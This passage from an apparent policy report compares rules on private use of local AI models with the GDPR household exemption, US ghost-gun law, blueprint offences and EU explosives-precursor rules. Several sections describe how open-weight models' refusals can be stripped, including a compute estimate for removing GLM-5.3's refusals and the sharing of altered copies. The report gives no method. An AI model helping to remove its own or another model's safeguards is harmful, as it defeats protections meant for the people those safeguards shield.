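In his example, the woman learns of the video from friends, which weakens the objection that enforcement would mean monitoring homes. An authority could act on her complaint, as the Czech office acted on the suspect's enquiry about Ryneš's camera. But it would still need evidence. The man could deny that the video exists, or delete one copy and keep another, and the authority could not find out without examining his devices. So a narrower exemption would mainly help when the maker had boasted about the fake, shown it to somebody or admitted to it.

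Legislators could apply some of the GDPR's duties to household use without applying all of them. During the drafting of the 1995 directive, the EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, accepted the exemption but wanted some general principles to keep applying at home to guard against improper use. The principles came from Convention 108, a 1981 European treaty on data protection that had no household exemption. In 2013 the data protection authorities considered a short list of duties for private individuals, including light security measures, some transparency and a legal ground for processing. They decided against it, partly because they thought it might burden citizens too much.

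These duties would have very different effects in a home. A general duty of transparency could oblige a diarist to notify everyone she mentioned. A duty to have a legal ground would affect the maker of an intimate fake most, since he has no consent and could hardly show that his interest outweighs that of the woman depicted. To cover private fakes with as little effect on ordinary life as possible, legislators could apply only the legal-ground duty to realistic sexual images of identifiable people and leave the exemption otherwise unchanged. They would also have to respect the constitutional protection of the home.

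Van de Sloot is sceptical of the broader alternative of exempting private processing only when it is unlikely to cause harm. People would have to assess the risk beforehand, and he doubts that they would do so honestly, or at all. Many would invent a justification afterwards. For example, a man who intends to keep a fake to himself could always say that he expected no harm. Legislators would also have to decide whether psychological harm is enough and who determines that it has occurred.

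The household exemption can be defended as a protection of private life even if some private processing is harmful. The main argument is that some harms at home are better left to other laws than to an authority with general powers over everyone's data. The data protection authorities stressed that civil law on a person's image, family life and private sphere still applies when the household exemption does. The victim of a private fake may therefore have a claim under national law, although the details differ by country.

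Van de Sloot finds the exemption's present wording too unclear to keep and lists four alternatives worth considering, one of which is to delete the exemption. He does not, in the end, side with those who want to bring private deepfakes under the GDPR. Another of his alternatives would exempt whatever a person processes in the private sphere, and he thinks this may be the most elegant way of keeping an exemption. Deepfakes that are never shared would then stay outside the GDPR, and tort and criminal law would have to deal with any harm. That is a reasonable position if those laws cover the making of such pictures, since a data protection authority could do little about a picture on a private computer.

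### The revision of 2025 and 2026

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that changed the AI Act in July 2026. In its June position paper *GDPR* (2026), La villa numeris expected the EU to adopt this second package by the end of the year.

Narrowing the household exemption has not been a prominent aim of the GDPR revision. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is a draft of 20 February for negotiation among the member states. Its recitals 27 to 37 explain planned GDPR changes on matters such as the definition of personal data, scientific research, AI training, biometric checks and people's right to see their data. None of these recitals mentions household activities or private deepfakes.

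Germany, by contrast, asked for ways to exclude low-risk processing and "particular non-commercial activities" from the GDPR, as far as EU primary law and international law allow. Its request appears in the Council of the European Union's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a collection of responses from member states. Germany had volunteers partly in mind, so someone in Mrs Lindqvist's position might benefit. The effect on misuse would depend on the drafting. An exclusion for all non-commercial activities would cover a man who posts an intimate fake out of spite, whereas one limited to selected low-risk activities would not.

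The Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data would make little difference to people who target someone they know. Under its draft recital, information is not personal data for a person or organisation without means reasonably likely to identify the individual concerned. A man who builds a file on his former partner knows who she is, so the file would still be personal data for him.

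The proposals on AI training could matter more for local models, because they concern the developer. The Commission acknowledges in its draft recitals that personal data, including sensitive data, may remain in a model after training. This suggests that a man who fine-tunes an image model on one woman's photographs and uploads the weights might be publishing data about her before anyone generates an image with it. If so, he would lose the exemption by sharing the model.

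For larger developers, the draft would allow some sensitive data to remain in a model if removing them took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model. The developer would then have to protect those data effectively from disclosure and from use in the model's outputs. An output filter could help only with a hosted model. If the EU adopts this condition and authorities apply it strictly, developers of open-weight models may have to remove such data before release or make them unrecoverable from the weights.

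## Firearms made at home for personal use

The household exemption dates from a time when one person at home could do little harm with other people's data. American gun law has a similar exemption, from a time when few people could build a working gun at home. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone in the business of making or selling firearms needs a federal licence. Licensed manufacturers must put a serial number on every gun, and licensed dealers must keep records and run background checks on buyers. The Act does not regulate private individuals who make guns outside that business. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, guidance from the federal firearms bureau, confirms that people who may lawfully own a gun may make one for personal use without a licence or other authorisation. They usually don't have to mark it either, because the duty to add a serial number applies only to licence holders,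 as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains.

The exemption has limits. Someone with a felony conviction may not make a gun or buy one. Anyone who wants to make a silencer or a short-barrelled rifle must first get ATF's approval and register it. The federal government does not know who has made other kinds of guns at home.

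For most of the Act's history this mattered little, because building a gun took machine tools and the skill to use them. A criminal could more easily steal a gun or have a friend with a clean record buy one. But the exemption also has an older justification, that Americans have made their own guns since before independence. Once gun-making becomes easy, legislators have a reason to reconsider home manufacture if it was tolerable because it was rare, but if it is part of a traditional right, the number of people able to do it makes no difference.

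### Kits and printers

A gun's serial number goes on its frame or receiver, the main structural part that holds the firing parts. Federal law treats this part alone as a firearm, while people can generally buy barrels, triggers and springs without a background check. Whether a sale is regulated therefore depends largely on when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a receiver. ATF used to classify many partly finished receivers, known in the trade as "80%" receivers, as not yet firearms. Companies could sell these without serial numbers or background checks, and some sold them in kits with the other parts and the tools.

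The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, says in its summary of the later Supreme Court case that one such kit, "Buy Build Shoot", took about 20 minutes to assemble with common tools. The company had done nearly all the skilled work, but the buyer was legally the maker, so the exemption for personal use applied.

3D printing can remove the need for a kit. In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. The US State Department made the company take the files down within days, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. Injury Matters' *Australian Institute of Criminology Digital Firearms Report* notes that the design and quality of printed guns have improved significantly since then. Many newer designs combine a printed frame, the one part that US federal law controls, with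 ordinary metal parts.

Kits seem to have mattered more than printers so far, at least in the illegal trade. The Smoking Gun, a gun-control site, reports from ATF data that 82 percent of the homemade guns in trafficking investigations came from commercial kits. The share could differ among guns that their makers kept.

### What police recover

When American police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it. ATF uses the serial number to follow the records from the manufacturer to the first buyer. This almost never works without a serial number, but the requests still provide a count of unmarked guns, often called ghost guns. Police submitted about 1,600 of them in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to the Supreme Court's opinion, as quoted by Law & Crime. Later figures from the U.S. Department of Justice show 27,490 in 2023 and a total of 92,702 from 2017 through 2023.

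These figures count suspected home-made guns that police recovered and reported. They include guns that nobody has used and omit those that police never found, so they do not measure how many people made guns or how many guns were fired in crimes. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, ATF's category also includes conversion devices, which are small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. ATF attributes the recent rise partly to changes in police practice. Officers who have learned to recognise home-made guns will report some that they might have missed in 2017. The number in criminal hands almost certainly rose a great deal, but probably by less than the seventeenfold increase in the count.

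*The Supply Side of Violence*, a report by the gun control advocacy group Everytown, puts home-made guns at only 4 percent of the crime guns that police recovered and ATF traced in those seven years. The Justice Department links nearly 1,700 of these home-made guns to homicides and over 4,000 to other violent crimes. Some of those offenders would have found another gun, so the harm added by easy home manufacture is lower than these numbers, but nobody knows by how much.

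### The 2022 rule and the Supreme Court

ATF responded in April 2022 with a rule aimed at companies that sold kits and part-finished frames. It said in the Federal Register (2022) that these products let people make firearms "quickly and easily", without records or background checks. The rule extended the definition of a firearm to any parts kit that a person can "readily" complete into a working gun, and made a similar change for frames and receivers. Sellers of these products then had to be licensed, mark them with serial numbers and run background checks on buyers, as they would for finished guns.

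Whether a person can complete a product "readily" depends on time, ease, expertise, equipment, cost and the availability of parts. ATF may also consider the templates, tools, instructions and marketing that a seller supplies with the product. A solid block of metal is not a receiver, even if a skilled machinist could turn it into one.

FastBound, which sells record-keeping software to gun dealers, says in its *FAQ* for them that the rule still allows individuals to make guns at home and does not require them to mark their own. A home-made gun needs a serial number only when it reaches a licensed business. A dealer who takes one into stock must mark it within seven days or before passing it on, whichever is sooner.

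Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, arguing that a box of parts was not a "weapon" as the 1968 Act uses the word. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge 7–2 in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that words for man-made objects can apply to unfinished ones when the intended function is obvious, much as people call an incomplete manuscript a novel. The Act also expressly covers starter guns, which fire blanks but can be converted to fire bullets, and some kits take no more work to complete than that conversion does. Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’* (2025) quotes his observation that an "ordinary person, using ordinary tools, can finish the frame in minutes."

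Justice Thomas argued in dissent that an unfinished frame was not a frame, because Congress had included "readily be converted" in its definition of a weapon but not in its reference to frames and receivers. The textual argument is serious, but his reading would have let sellers avoid the serial-number requirement by leaving the last few minutes of work to the buyer.

The Court rejected only the challengers' claim that the rule conflicted with the Act in every application. Finding some products that the Act covered was enough to defeat that claim. A kit that needed much more work might still fall outside the Act, though Adam Winkler, a law professor quoted by MPR News (2025), thinks the Court's reasoning suggests that such kits would be rare. The Court decided only whether ATF had acted within the 1968 Act, and left constitutional objections for another case.

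Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, then raised those objections before Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas. According to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026), he held on 17 August 2026 that the rule violated the right to bear arms and was unconstitutionally vague. He blocked its enforcement against the company and the group's members for some of the company's products. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) adds that the order also protects future members, so people could presumably gain protection by joining the group. The rule remained in force for everyone else. The Justice Department had defended the rule in court, and Everytown expected the department to appeal.

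O'Connor based part of his decision on a tradition of "personal gunsmithing". He reasoned that a right to make a gun means little if the government restricts access to the components. If higher courts agree, the freedom to make guns at home would limit what legislators can require of parts suppliers. *VanDerStok* had allowed ATF to regulate those suppliers without regulating private makers.

There is little evidence of what the rule achieved. OPB's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks* (2025) reports that numbers of ghost guns have levelled off or fallen in several major cities since ATF completed the rule. National counts are similar. ASIS International gives 54,722 recoveries for 2022 and 2023 together, which implies 27,232 for 2022. Recoveries therefore rose by more than 40 percent between 2021 and 2022 but by only 1 percent in 2023, the first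 full year under the rule.

This timing is consistent with an effect but does not establish one. Homicides were falling across the country in 2023, and several states had introduced their own restrictions. Guns built from earlier kits were still in circulation, which would hide part of any effect. A better test would compare places where the rule changed what people could buy with places where state law had already banned unmarked kits.

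### Places that went further

Some American states regulate people who make guns at home as well as those who sell them. Since 2018 California has required people to get a serial number from the state before they make a gun, and several other states also require numbers on home-made guns. Someone planning a crime is unlikely to apply for a number, but the requirement lets police bring a charge when they find an unmarked gun, without having to prove what its owner meant to do with it.

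Other proposals would regulate 3D printers. A 2023 New York bill would have required criminal background checks on people buying printers capable of making guns. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed requiring printers to block the production of gun parts. The printers would have to recognise the parts by their shape, and owners could try to evade this by altering the design or replacing the printer's software. Refusals in a downloaded model have much the same weakness, because the user controls the model just as the owner controls the printer.

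New South Wales instead made it an offence to possess the file. Under the *Firearms and Weapons Prohibition Legislation Amendment Act 2015*, anyone who has a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine faces up to 14 years in prison. The law also covers people who control a file on somebody else's computer, even outside the state, so moving it to a foreign cloud service does not avoid the offence. Curiosity and personal use are not defences. Licensed gunmakers are exempt for guns they are licensed to make, and researchers need the Attorney General's written approval beforehand. People have a defence if they didn't know they had the file, or if they received it unasked and took reasonable steps to get rid of it.

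In NSW, possessing a blueprint file for an ordinary rifle carries a higher maximum penalty than building the rifle. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Firearms and prohibited weapons offences*, a sentencing guide for judges, lists a maximum of 10 years in prison for making an ordinary gun without authority and 20 years for making a pistol or a prohibited gun. Courts can sentence well below the maximum, and many printed guns are pistols, but the comparison suggests that legislators set the blueprint penalty with the worst cases in mind.

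The offence of possessing plans for firearms lets police act before anyone has made a gun, but only if they find the file. *Man charged by NSW JCTT for possessing plans for firearms* (Australian Federal Police, 2021) describes a case in which officers were already investigating imported gun parts and an alleged supporter of violent extremism. They searched a 26-year-old man under a warrant and allegedly found a blueprint on his phone. Without the existing investigation, they probably would not have known about the blueprint.

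More Australian states have since adopted such laws, including South Australia, whose law took effect in February 2026. South Australia Police's *New Legislation 3D Digital Blueprints for Firearms* explains that licensed owners may keep blueprints of guns they lawfully own, and that researchers need permits and must report any security breach within 24 hours of detecting it. Tasmania's offence applies only to files for use with 3D printers or electronic milling machines, according to Tasmania Police's *Digital blueprints of firearms and firearm parts* (2024).

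The federal parliament passed a much broader law after two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Firearms and Customs Laws) Act 2026* (2026) sets a maximum penalty of five years in prison for using the internet to obtain material that gives instructions for making guns or explosives, or that "supports or facilitates" making them. It is also an offence to keep such material on a computer after obtaining it online. The instructions don't have to work. The exceptions include licensed gunmakers and reasonable research, but not personal use as such.

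Under this law, a man who asks a model running on his laptop how to make a gun, and saves the answer, would seem to fall outside the possession offence because he did not get the instructions from the internet. But the court must presume that he did unless he proves otherwise. The model's weights did come from the internet, and if the law is read literally, a general-purpose model that can explain gunmaking might count as material that facilitates it. Parliament is unlikely to have meant that, and a court would probably look for a narrower reading. Possession of a model fine-tuned on gun designs would be much easier to prosecute.

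It is hard to tell how well blueprint laws work. The Australian Institute of Criminology surveyed 9,951 online adults in late 2024 for *The availability and purchase of digital firearms products among online Australians*. AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that 2.4 percent had seen digital gun products for sale on the public internet, and that about 1 percent had bought one or knew someone who had. The products were evidently still available, but there is no comparable figure for Australia without the laws.

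### How far the comparison with model weights holds

Ghost guns and local models have both weakened the assumption that private individuals lack the skill to do much harm. In each case, someone else does the difficult work beforehand, and the user does not need to understand how it was done. The maker of a gun kit supplies a nearly finished frame, and the publisher of an altered model supplies weights modified to remove refusals.

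The "readily" test in the 2022 rule transfers well to AI. Before the rule, a product could escape regulation because its buyer had to do a few minutes' work to finish it. A regulator who judged an open-weight model by its refusals would make a similar mistake if users could easily remove them. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took expertise, but downloading an altered copy did not. The test would therefore have to consider what other people are likely to publish, as well as what each user could do alone.

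But the Supreme Court also relied on the obvious purpose of a gun kit, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. If ease of conversion were enough, a rule could cover almost every capable open-weight model, including those hospitals and programmers use. The comparison is closer for an image model built to undress people in photographs.

Regulating the seller works better for kits than for weights. A company has to make and ship a new kit for every gun, so a rule that stops its sales also limits how many more guns people can make from its kits. Published weights are more like the Liberator files, which people had already copied by the time the State Department acted, so a rule on developers has to apply before release.

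The American distinction between businesses and hobbyists also transfers poorly to AI models. A hobbyist can make only a limited number of guns, and someone who makes enough to arm hundreds of people will usually be selling them, so licensing requirements roughly track how much harm a maker could cause. A volunteer who alters a model, however, can give it to 10,000 people at no extra cost and never earn anything. Legislators would do better to consider how widely someone distributes model files than whether they do it for profit.

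Private use of a local model can also do harm on a larger scale than private use of a gun. A gun endangers people within its range, and its owner has to be there or hand it to someone else. One local model, running unattended, can write to thousands of fraud victims or search many programs for flaws. This is a reason to worry more about some private uses of models, but not all. A man who makes one intimate fake of a neighbour has one immediate victim, and a model cannot physically injure anyone unless a person or machine acts on its output.

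Police can find a gun on a suspect or at a crime scene, and count it even when they cannot trace it. ATF says it used its figures on recovered home-made guns in developing the 2022 rule. Misuse of a locally run model seldom leaves behind an object that police can recover and count. Legislators who wait for a rise as clear as the one from 1,600 to 19,000 recovered guns may therefore wait indefinitely, even if misuse is growing. Serial numbers on models would also help little, because investigators rarely recover the model.

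Blueprint laws are the closest parallel to a ban on possessing weights, because they also cover files that people can copy and hide. They have little effect on most of the public, since few people without an interest in guns have any use for a printable pistol. A ban on a capable general-purpose model would take a useful tool from many law-abiding people, and enforcing it would still depend on police searching the right computer. Legislators can reduce that loss by banning only models made for a particular crime, as some have done with image generators made to produce child abuse material.

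## Explosives precursors: stricter rules for private persons than for businesses

European Union law on explosives precursors reverses the personal use exemption by restricting private persons more than businesses. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bars members of the general public from acquiring, importing, possessing or using certain chemicals above set concentrations, though a farmer or a company may buy them. It defines a "member of the general public" as any person or organisation acting for purposes unconnected with its trade, business or profession.

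This test is close to the AI Act's test for private users, since both depend on the purpose and not on the person's qualifications. However, the precursor rules are stricter for private users, whereas the AI Act exempts them. A chemist who buys acid for her laboratory is a professional user, but if she buys the same acid for a hobby, she is a member of the public.

Someone who wants the household exemption has to claim a private purpose, and nobody can ask him to prove it. Because the rules on explosives precursors are stricter for private persons, a buyer who wants to avoid them has to claim a professional purpose instead, and a shop can ask for a company number. He can still lie, but he has to prepare for it, and there will be a record of his false claim.

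### How the rules work

The regulation has two lists of nine chemicals each. Chemicals on the first list are restricted above a set concentration. Those on the second are reportable, so anyone may buy them at any concentration, but sellers watch for suspicious purchases. Acetone, a common solvent, is on the second list.

The EU considered the threat, the volume of trade, and whether a weaker product would still work for ordinary uses when deciding how to treat each chemical. The public can buy hydrogen peroxide, for example, at up to 12 percent. Products below the limits need no licence, but sellers must still report suspicious purchases of them.

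Member states may license private persons to exceed the limits for four of the nine restricted chemicals, up to a second, higher limit, which is 35 percent for hydrogen peroxide. The licensing authority must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether something weaker would do, how they will store it, and whether they have a criminal record anywhere in the EU. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate. A licence lasts at most three years.

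Most EU countries don't offer private persons a licence for restricted explosives precursors. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 16 countries with a prohibition and eight with some form of licensing, and does not classify Austria, Germany or Spain.

Sellers do most of the checking. They must see a private customer's identity document and licence at every sale and write the amount on the licence. They must ask a business for proof of identity, the nature of its trade, any company registration number and the intended use, and judge whether that use fits the trade. They can skip these questions for a year after the last check if the business's orders don't change significantly. They keep the records for 18 months. Giving something away counts as supply, so a licensed hobbyist may not pass a bottle to an unlicensed friend.

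Shops and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of forming the suspicion, even if they refused the sale. This duty covers chemicals on both lists and every kind of customer. The European Union's warning signs include a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity, won't show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Marketplaces don't have to monitor everything on their sites, and they aren't liable under the regulation for missing a suspicious sale if their detection procedures were reasonable.

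Enforcing these rules does not routinely require inspectors to enter homes. The ban on possession applies there, and police can use it when they find a restricted chemical in a search, but day to day the scheme relies on sellers noticing something suspicious. It therefore largely avoids the objection that enforcing rules against private persons means watching them at home.

### Why the EU gave up registration

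An earlier regulation, adopted in 2013 and applied from September 2014, had the same basic aim but let each state choose between a ban, licences and registration. Under registration, a private person could buy a restricted chemical without prior approval if the seller recorded the sale and the buyer's identity.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018), which prepared the replacement, explains why registration failed. Terrorists were willing to identify themselves, especially if they expected to die in the attack. After attacks, investigators reportedly found many cases in which the perpetrators had bought precursors in several places under their real names. The registers had stopped nobody, and the police could learn of a purchase from them in time only if somebody passed on the entry.

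Registration may work better against other offenders, such as fraudsters, who want to keep their money and stay out of prison and so have good reason to avoid giving their names. The failure of the precursor registers is therefore weak evidence about how fraudsters would react to identity checks for AI services, but stronger evidence about how people planning a mass killing would.

States also differed on whether to grant or refuse licences by default. Sellers complained that the law did not define professional use clearly, and some online suppliers sold to anyone because they did not consider themselves bound by it. The 2019 regulation, which has applied since February 2021, dropped registration, set common criteria for licences, defined professional users and gave marketplaces explicit duties.

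It also let people who had already lawfully bought a newly restricted chemical keep and use it for one more year.

### Evidence of effects

The European Commission's evaluation of the 2013 rules found that fewer precursors were on the market and that some companies had withdrawn products. Some countries reported significantly fewer police cases involving precursors. Shops' reports helped to stop several attacks. The Commission cites a plan to attack a cycle race in Frankfurt in 2015, which police prevented partly because a shop had reported a suspicious purchase.

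But in some investigated cases, terrorists had obtained chemicals that the regulation covered, either legally or at least without stealing them. Deaths from terrorist explosions in the EU also rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, soon after the rules began to apply. The rise is weak evidence of the rules' effect, because a handful of large attacks accounts for most of the deaths, and nobody knows how many more there would have been without the law. The Commission also withheld details of incidents to avoid exposing weaknesses, so outsiders can't check its judgment case by case.

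The 2019 regulation should produce better figures, since governments must now tell the Commission every year how many suspicious transactions sellers reported, how many licence applications the authorities received and how many licences they issued. But reports could rise either because there are more plots or because shop assistants are more alert, much as American counts of home-made guns depend partly on what police have learned to recognise. Licence counts also leave out people who gave up a hobby because of the procedure.

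The regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by 2 February 2026. The Commission said in its counter-terrorism agenda of 26 February that a review was still under way. According to Europalov, a Norwegian service that follows EU legislation, the new version may cover more than explosives because the Commission has considered adding other high-risk chemicals that attackers could misuse.

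The rules also burden hobbyists. In some countries that license private buyers, the Commission found that people had significant difficulty finding restricted products in shops. This is predictable, since a shop that sells a few bottles a year has little reason to train staff and keep records for them. A licence is then of limited use. In the same reports, the Commission credited the scarcity with reducing illegal use, so scarcity accounts for part of the burden on hobbyists and part of the security benefit.

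### The bomber who bought as a farmer

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in the government quarter of Oslo, then 69 more in a shooting on the island of Utøya. He had registered a farming business two years earlier and moved to a rented farm that spring. This let him order several tonnes of fertiliser from an agricultural supplier, which had no obvious reason to doubt him. A law restricting only private buyers would not have stopped the order.

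The attack came before both regulations, so it doesn't show that either failed, but it does show how much a professional exemption depends on the seller noticing a suspicious order. The 2019 regulation would have required a seller of restricted fertiliser to ask for his identity, his company number and his intended use, and he could have answered all three convincingly. Part-time farmers count as professionals, and a farmer's status does not necessarily depend on how much land he works. The best chance of catching him would have been for a seller who knew the farm to notice that the order was too large for it.

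Customs had also given Breivik's name to the Norwegian security service months earlier because of a small payment to a Polish chemicals seller, but the service did not follow it up in time. A duty to report within 24 hours achieves little if the authorities don't act on the report promptly.

Other attackers have falsely claimed professional use with less preparation. The Commission's 2018 assessment mentions recent attacks for which people bought precursors in shops this way. A Commission report on the 2013 rules had already proposed extending them to professional users, according to a European Parliament summary. The 2019 regulation partly did this by defining who counts as a professional and requiring sellers to check.

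### Licences in Britain, black powder in America

Great Britain licenses private buyers of explosives precursors and poisons. *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors*, official guidance from 2023, lists a fee of £39.50 for a licence lasting up to three years. The Home Office checks each applicant's criminal record and health. It automatically refuses applicants who could use a safer product, as they could for unblocking pipes and most cleaning. Licence holders must report later convictions, including for motoring offences, and any change in their mental health that might affect how safely they handle the chemicals. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for possessing a regulated chemical without a licence or supplying one to an unlicensed member of the public.

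The differences between countries can look arbitrary to a hobbyist. Some model aircraft engines burn fuel that contains nitromethane, which the EU restricts above 16 percent and Britain above 30. Someone whose fuel contains 25 percent needs a licence in Sweden but not in Britain. France prohibits private possession above the EU limit, so a hobbyist there has to use fuel with less nitromethane.

American federal law gives private people more freedom with black powder (traditional gunpowder), a finished explosive, than European law gives them with some explosive ingredients. Receiving explosives generally requires a federal licence or permit, under ATF's *§ 555.26 Prohibited shipment, transportation, receipt, possession, or distribution of explosive materials*. But people without one may buy up to 50 pounds (about 23 kg) of commercially made black powder if they intend to use it solely for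 sporting, recreational or cultural purposes in antique firearms or certain antique devices. Congress adopted the 50-pound limit in 1975, according to the amendment notes in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020).

The exemption has a quantity limit and a purpose test, and sellers can do little to enforce either. A buyer who wants the powder for any other purpose needs a licence or permit, whatever the quantity, but ATF requires no form for an exempt purchase. An ATF circular shows that the agency abolished the old form in 1982 and told sellers they need not keep records of these sales. Someone planning an attack can therefore buy the powder in the same way as a musket owner. Without records, a seller also can't tell whether a customer has already bought 50 pounds elsewhere.

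The conditions still have some legal use. If police find the powder with evidence of another purpose, the buyer loses the exemption and prosecutors can charge him with receiving explosives without a permit. ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2014) says that some criminal offences apply even to exempt powder. European sellers have a duty to help find suspects, but the American rule mainly helps after police have found one.

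### Published weights

The precursor scheme works, to the extent that it does, because private persons have to get a scarce physical good from a supplier and few of them have a good reason to want it. Almost none of these conditions hold for published model weights.

At least the first download of a model involves a supplier, such as a website, which could require identification before releasing the file. It would not matter that the download is free, since the precursor rules also cover free supply. But a downloaded model never runs out, so its owner doesn't have to return to the supplier, as someone who has used up a chemical must, and can copy it for others. The supplier therefore has only one opportunity to notice something wrong, and none with people who get a copy from a friend.

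Model downloads also lack the warning signs that chemical purchases can give. A shop assistant can see that a customer wants far more of a chemical than any household needs, but a would-be fraudster and a student each download the same file once, and neither has to explain what it is for.

Limit values would be harder to apply to AI models than to chemicals. A 12 percent solution of hydrogen peroxide doesn't get stronger over time, so the EU can keep the same limit until attackers change their methods. AI models of a given size keep getting more capable, so a limit would have to be based on measured ability, and regulators would need to test new models continually. The EU gave the Commission power to change the limits for chemicals and add reportable ones without a new law. A similar power for AI could keep the limit up to date, but in practice each change would apply only to later releases,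 because people would already have the earlier models.

The number of legitimate users makes the largest difference. Suppose ten people who intend serious harm apply for a licence, and the official check catches 80 percent of them but wrongly refuses 5 percent of everyone else. With 2,000 applicants in total, the authority refuses about 108 people, eight of them dangerous, and could look into every case. With a million applicants, it refuses about 50,000 people to stop the same eight.

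Staff costs would be a smaller problem than the licensing criteria. If each application took an hour, a million of them would occupy about 625 officials for a year, and a fee like the British one would cover much of their pay. But most applicants would be asking permission to do something ordinary, such as summarising their letters in private, and the criteria fit such requests badly. An official could suggest a hosted model as the safer alternative, but that would mean sending the letters to a company, which the applicant wanted to avoid.

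Licensing would make more sense for models with few legitimate private users, such as one fine-tuned on dangerous biology, but it would still rely on suppliers to check licences. Chemicals have sellers who can do this, whereas a model file can pass directly from one private person to another. Volunteers share altered models for free, often under false names, and a person who ignores a ban on sharing will not check licences either. The European Commission seems to have recognised this difference in its plans for weapons. In the same agenda that mentions the review of precursor sales, it announced a proposal to criminalise the illicit creation, possession and distribution of blueprints for 3D-printed guns.

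### Rented computers and expensive hardware

Rented computing fits the precursor model better. A cloud company sells a scarce good by the hour to customers who must keep returning, so it has repeated chances to notice suspicious behaviour and refuse further service. It could also recognise some of the signs on the EU's list, such as a refusal to provide identification or an unusual method of payment.

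A company that rents out servers would find unusual quantities harder to judge than a chemical seller does. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need a rented server with eight GPUs for about 75 hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Many students and small companies place orders of that size, and the rental company can't tell a harmful job from a harmless one by its length. It would have to look at what the customer was running, which is much more intrusive than asking a customer why they want acid. A reporting duty based only on payment and identity would be less intrusive but would miss anyone who behaved like a normal customer.

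Foreign suppliers are another weakness in both fields. The Commission complained in 2018 that sellers outside the EU could supply European consumers without having to verify professional use. Customs officers may open a parcel of chemicals at the border, but someone in Europe can rent a computer on another continent without anything passing through customs.

Hardware that can run the largest models is a physical product, and workstations costing €10,000 or more have fewer private buyers than laptops. A legislature could restrict private sales by using memory as the limit value. But a buyer needs only one machine, which can run every later model that fits in its memory, and that single order looks the same as a film editor's. As smaller models caught up, legislators would have to keep lowering the limit to keep the same abilities out of private hands, until it covered ordinary gaming computers,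 including those already in people's homes. The one-year transition for chemicals was tolerable because people could use up what they had, but their gaming computers would still work when the year ended.

A person could get around a rule that allowed businesses but not private persons to buy such machines by setting up a business, as Breivik did with his farm. He had to rent land and wait for deliveries to look like a farmer, whereas a person needs little more than a business registration and a computer to look like a freelance programmer, and in many cases really would be one.

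## Private possession of images and of the models that make them

A possession offence applies to whoever has the forbidden thing, however he got it, so unlike a licensing scheme it does not need a supplier who can check each buyer. Legislators who create these offences usually allow no exemption for personal use, so a private person is exempt only if a constitution protects him. American courts have found such protection for some images that people keep at home, including images made with a local model. The United Kingdom has instead passed a law against possessing certain models.

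### Three Supreme Court rulings

In the 1960s, officers searched Robert Stanley's house in Georgia for evidence of illegal betting and found three reels of obscene film. American law treats sexual material as obscene if it is patently offensive and lacks serious value, and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not stop states from banning its sale. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court overturned Stanley's conviction for possession. It rejected Georgia's argument that the state could protect his mind from the effects of the films, and said a state had no business controlling what a man reads or watches alone in his own house. Later rulings held that this right did not extend to selling obscene material, importing it or carrying it across state lines.

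The Court added in a footnote that its ruling did not affect laws against possessing drugs, guns or stolen goods. It also accepted that there might be compelling reasons to ban possession of some other recorded material, such as defence secrets. The footnote matters for AI because a court could compare a model to either a film or a tool.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court held that a state may ban the possession of child abuse images, even at home. Police had found four sexual photographs of adolescents in Osborne's house. Ohio wanted to protect the children in such pictures by destroying the market for them, not to control his thoughts. Such pictures were also a lasting record of the abuse, and evidence suggested that offenders used them to seduce other children.

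Congress extended the federal ban in 1996 to computer-generated images that only appeared to show a minor. The government argued that offenders could use the images to seduce children, that the images might encourage offenders to act, that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that prosecutors would otherwise struggle to prove that an image showed a real child.

The Supreme Court rejected all four of the government's arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It held that the government could not ban material for adults because children might see it, and that the link between the images and later crimes was too remote. It also reasoned that if generated images were a perfect substitute for real ones, few producers would risk prosecution by abusing children. The government could not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech. *Osborne* did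 not apply because it rested on harm to the children in the pictures, and generated images show no real children.

The 1996 law covered images that were not obscene, so the Court did not decide whether a ban limited to obscene images would be constitutional. It also did not rule on images made by altering a photograph of a real child, which it considered closer to real abuse images. In 2003, Congress passed a narrower law that covers obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists.

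### The case of Steven Anderegg

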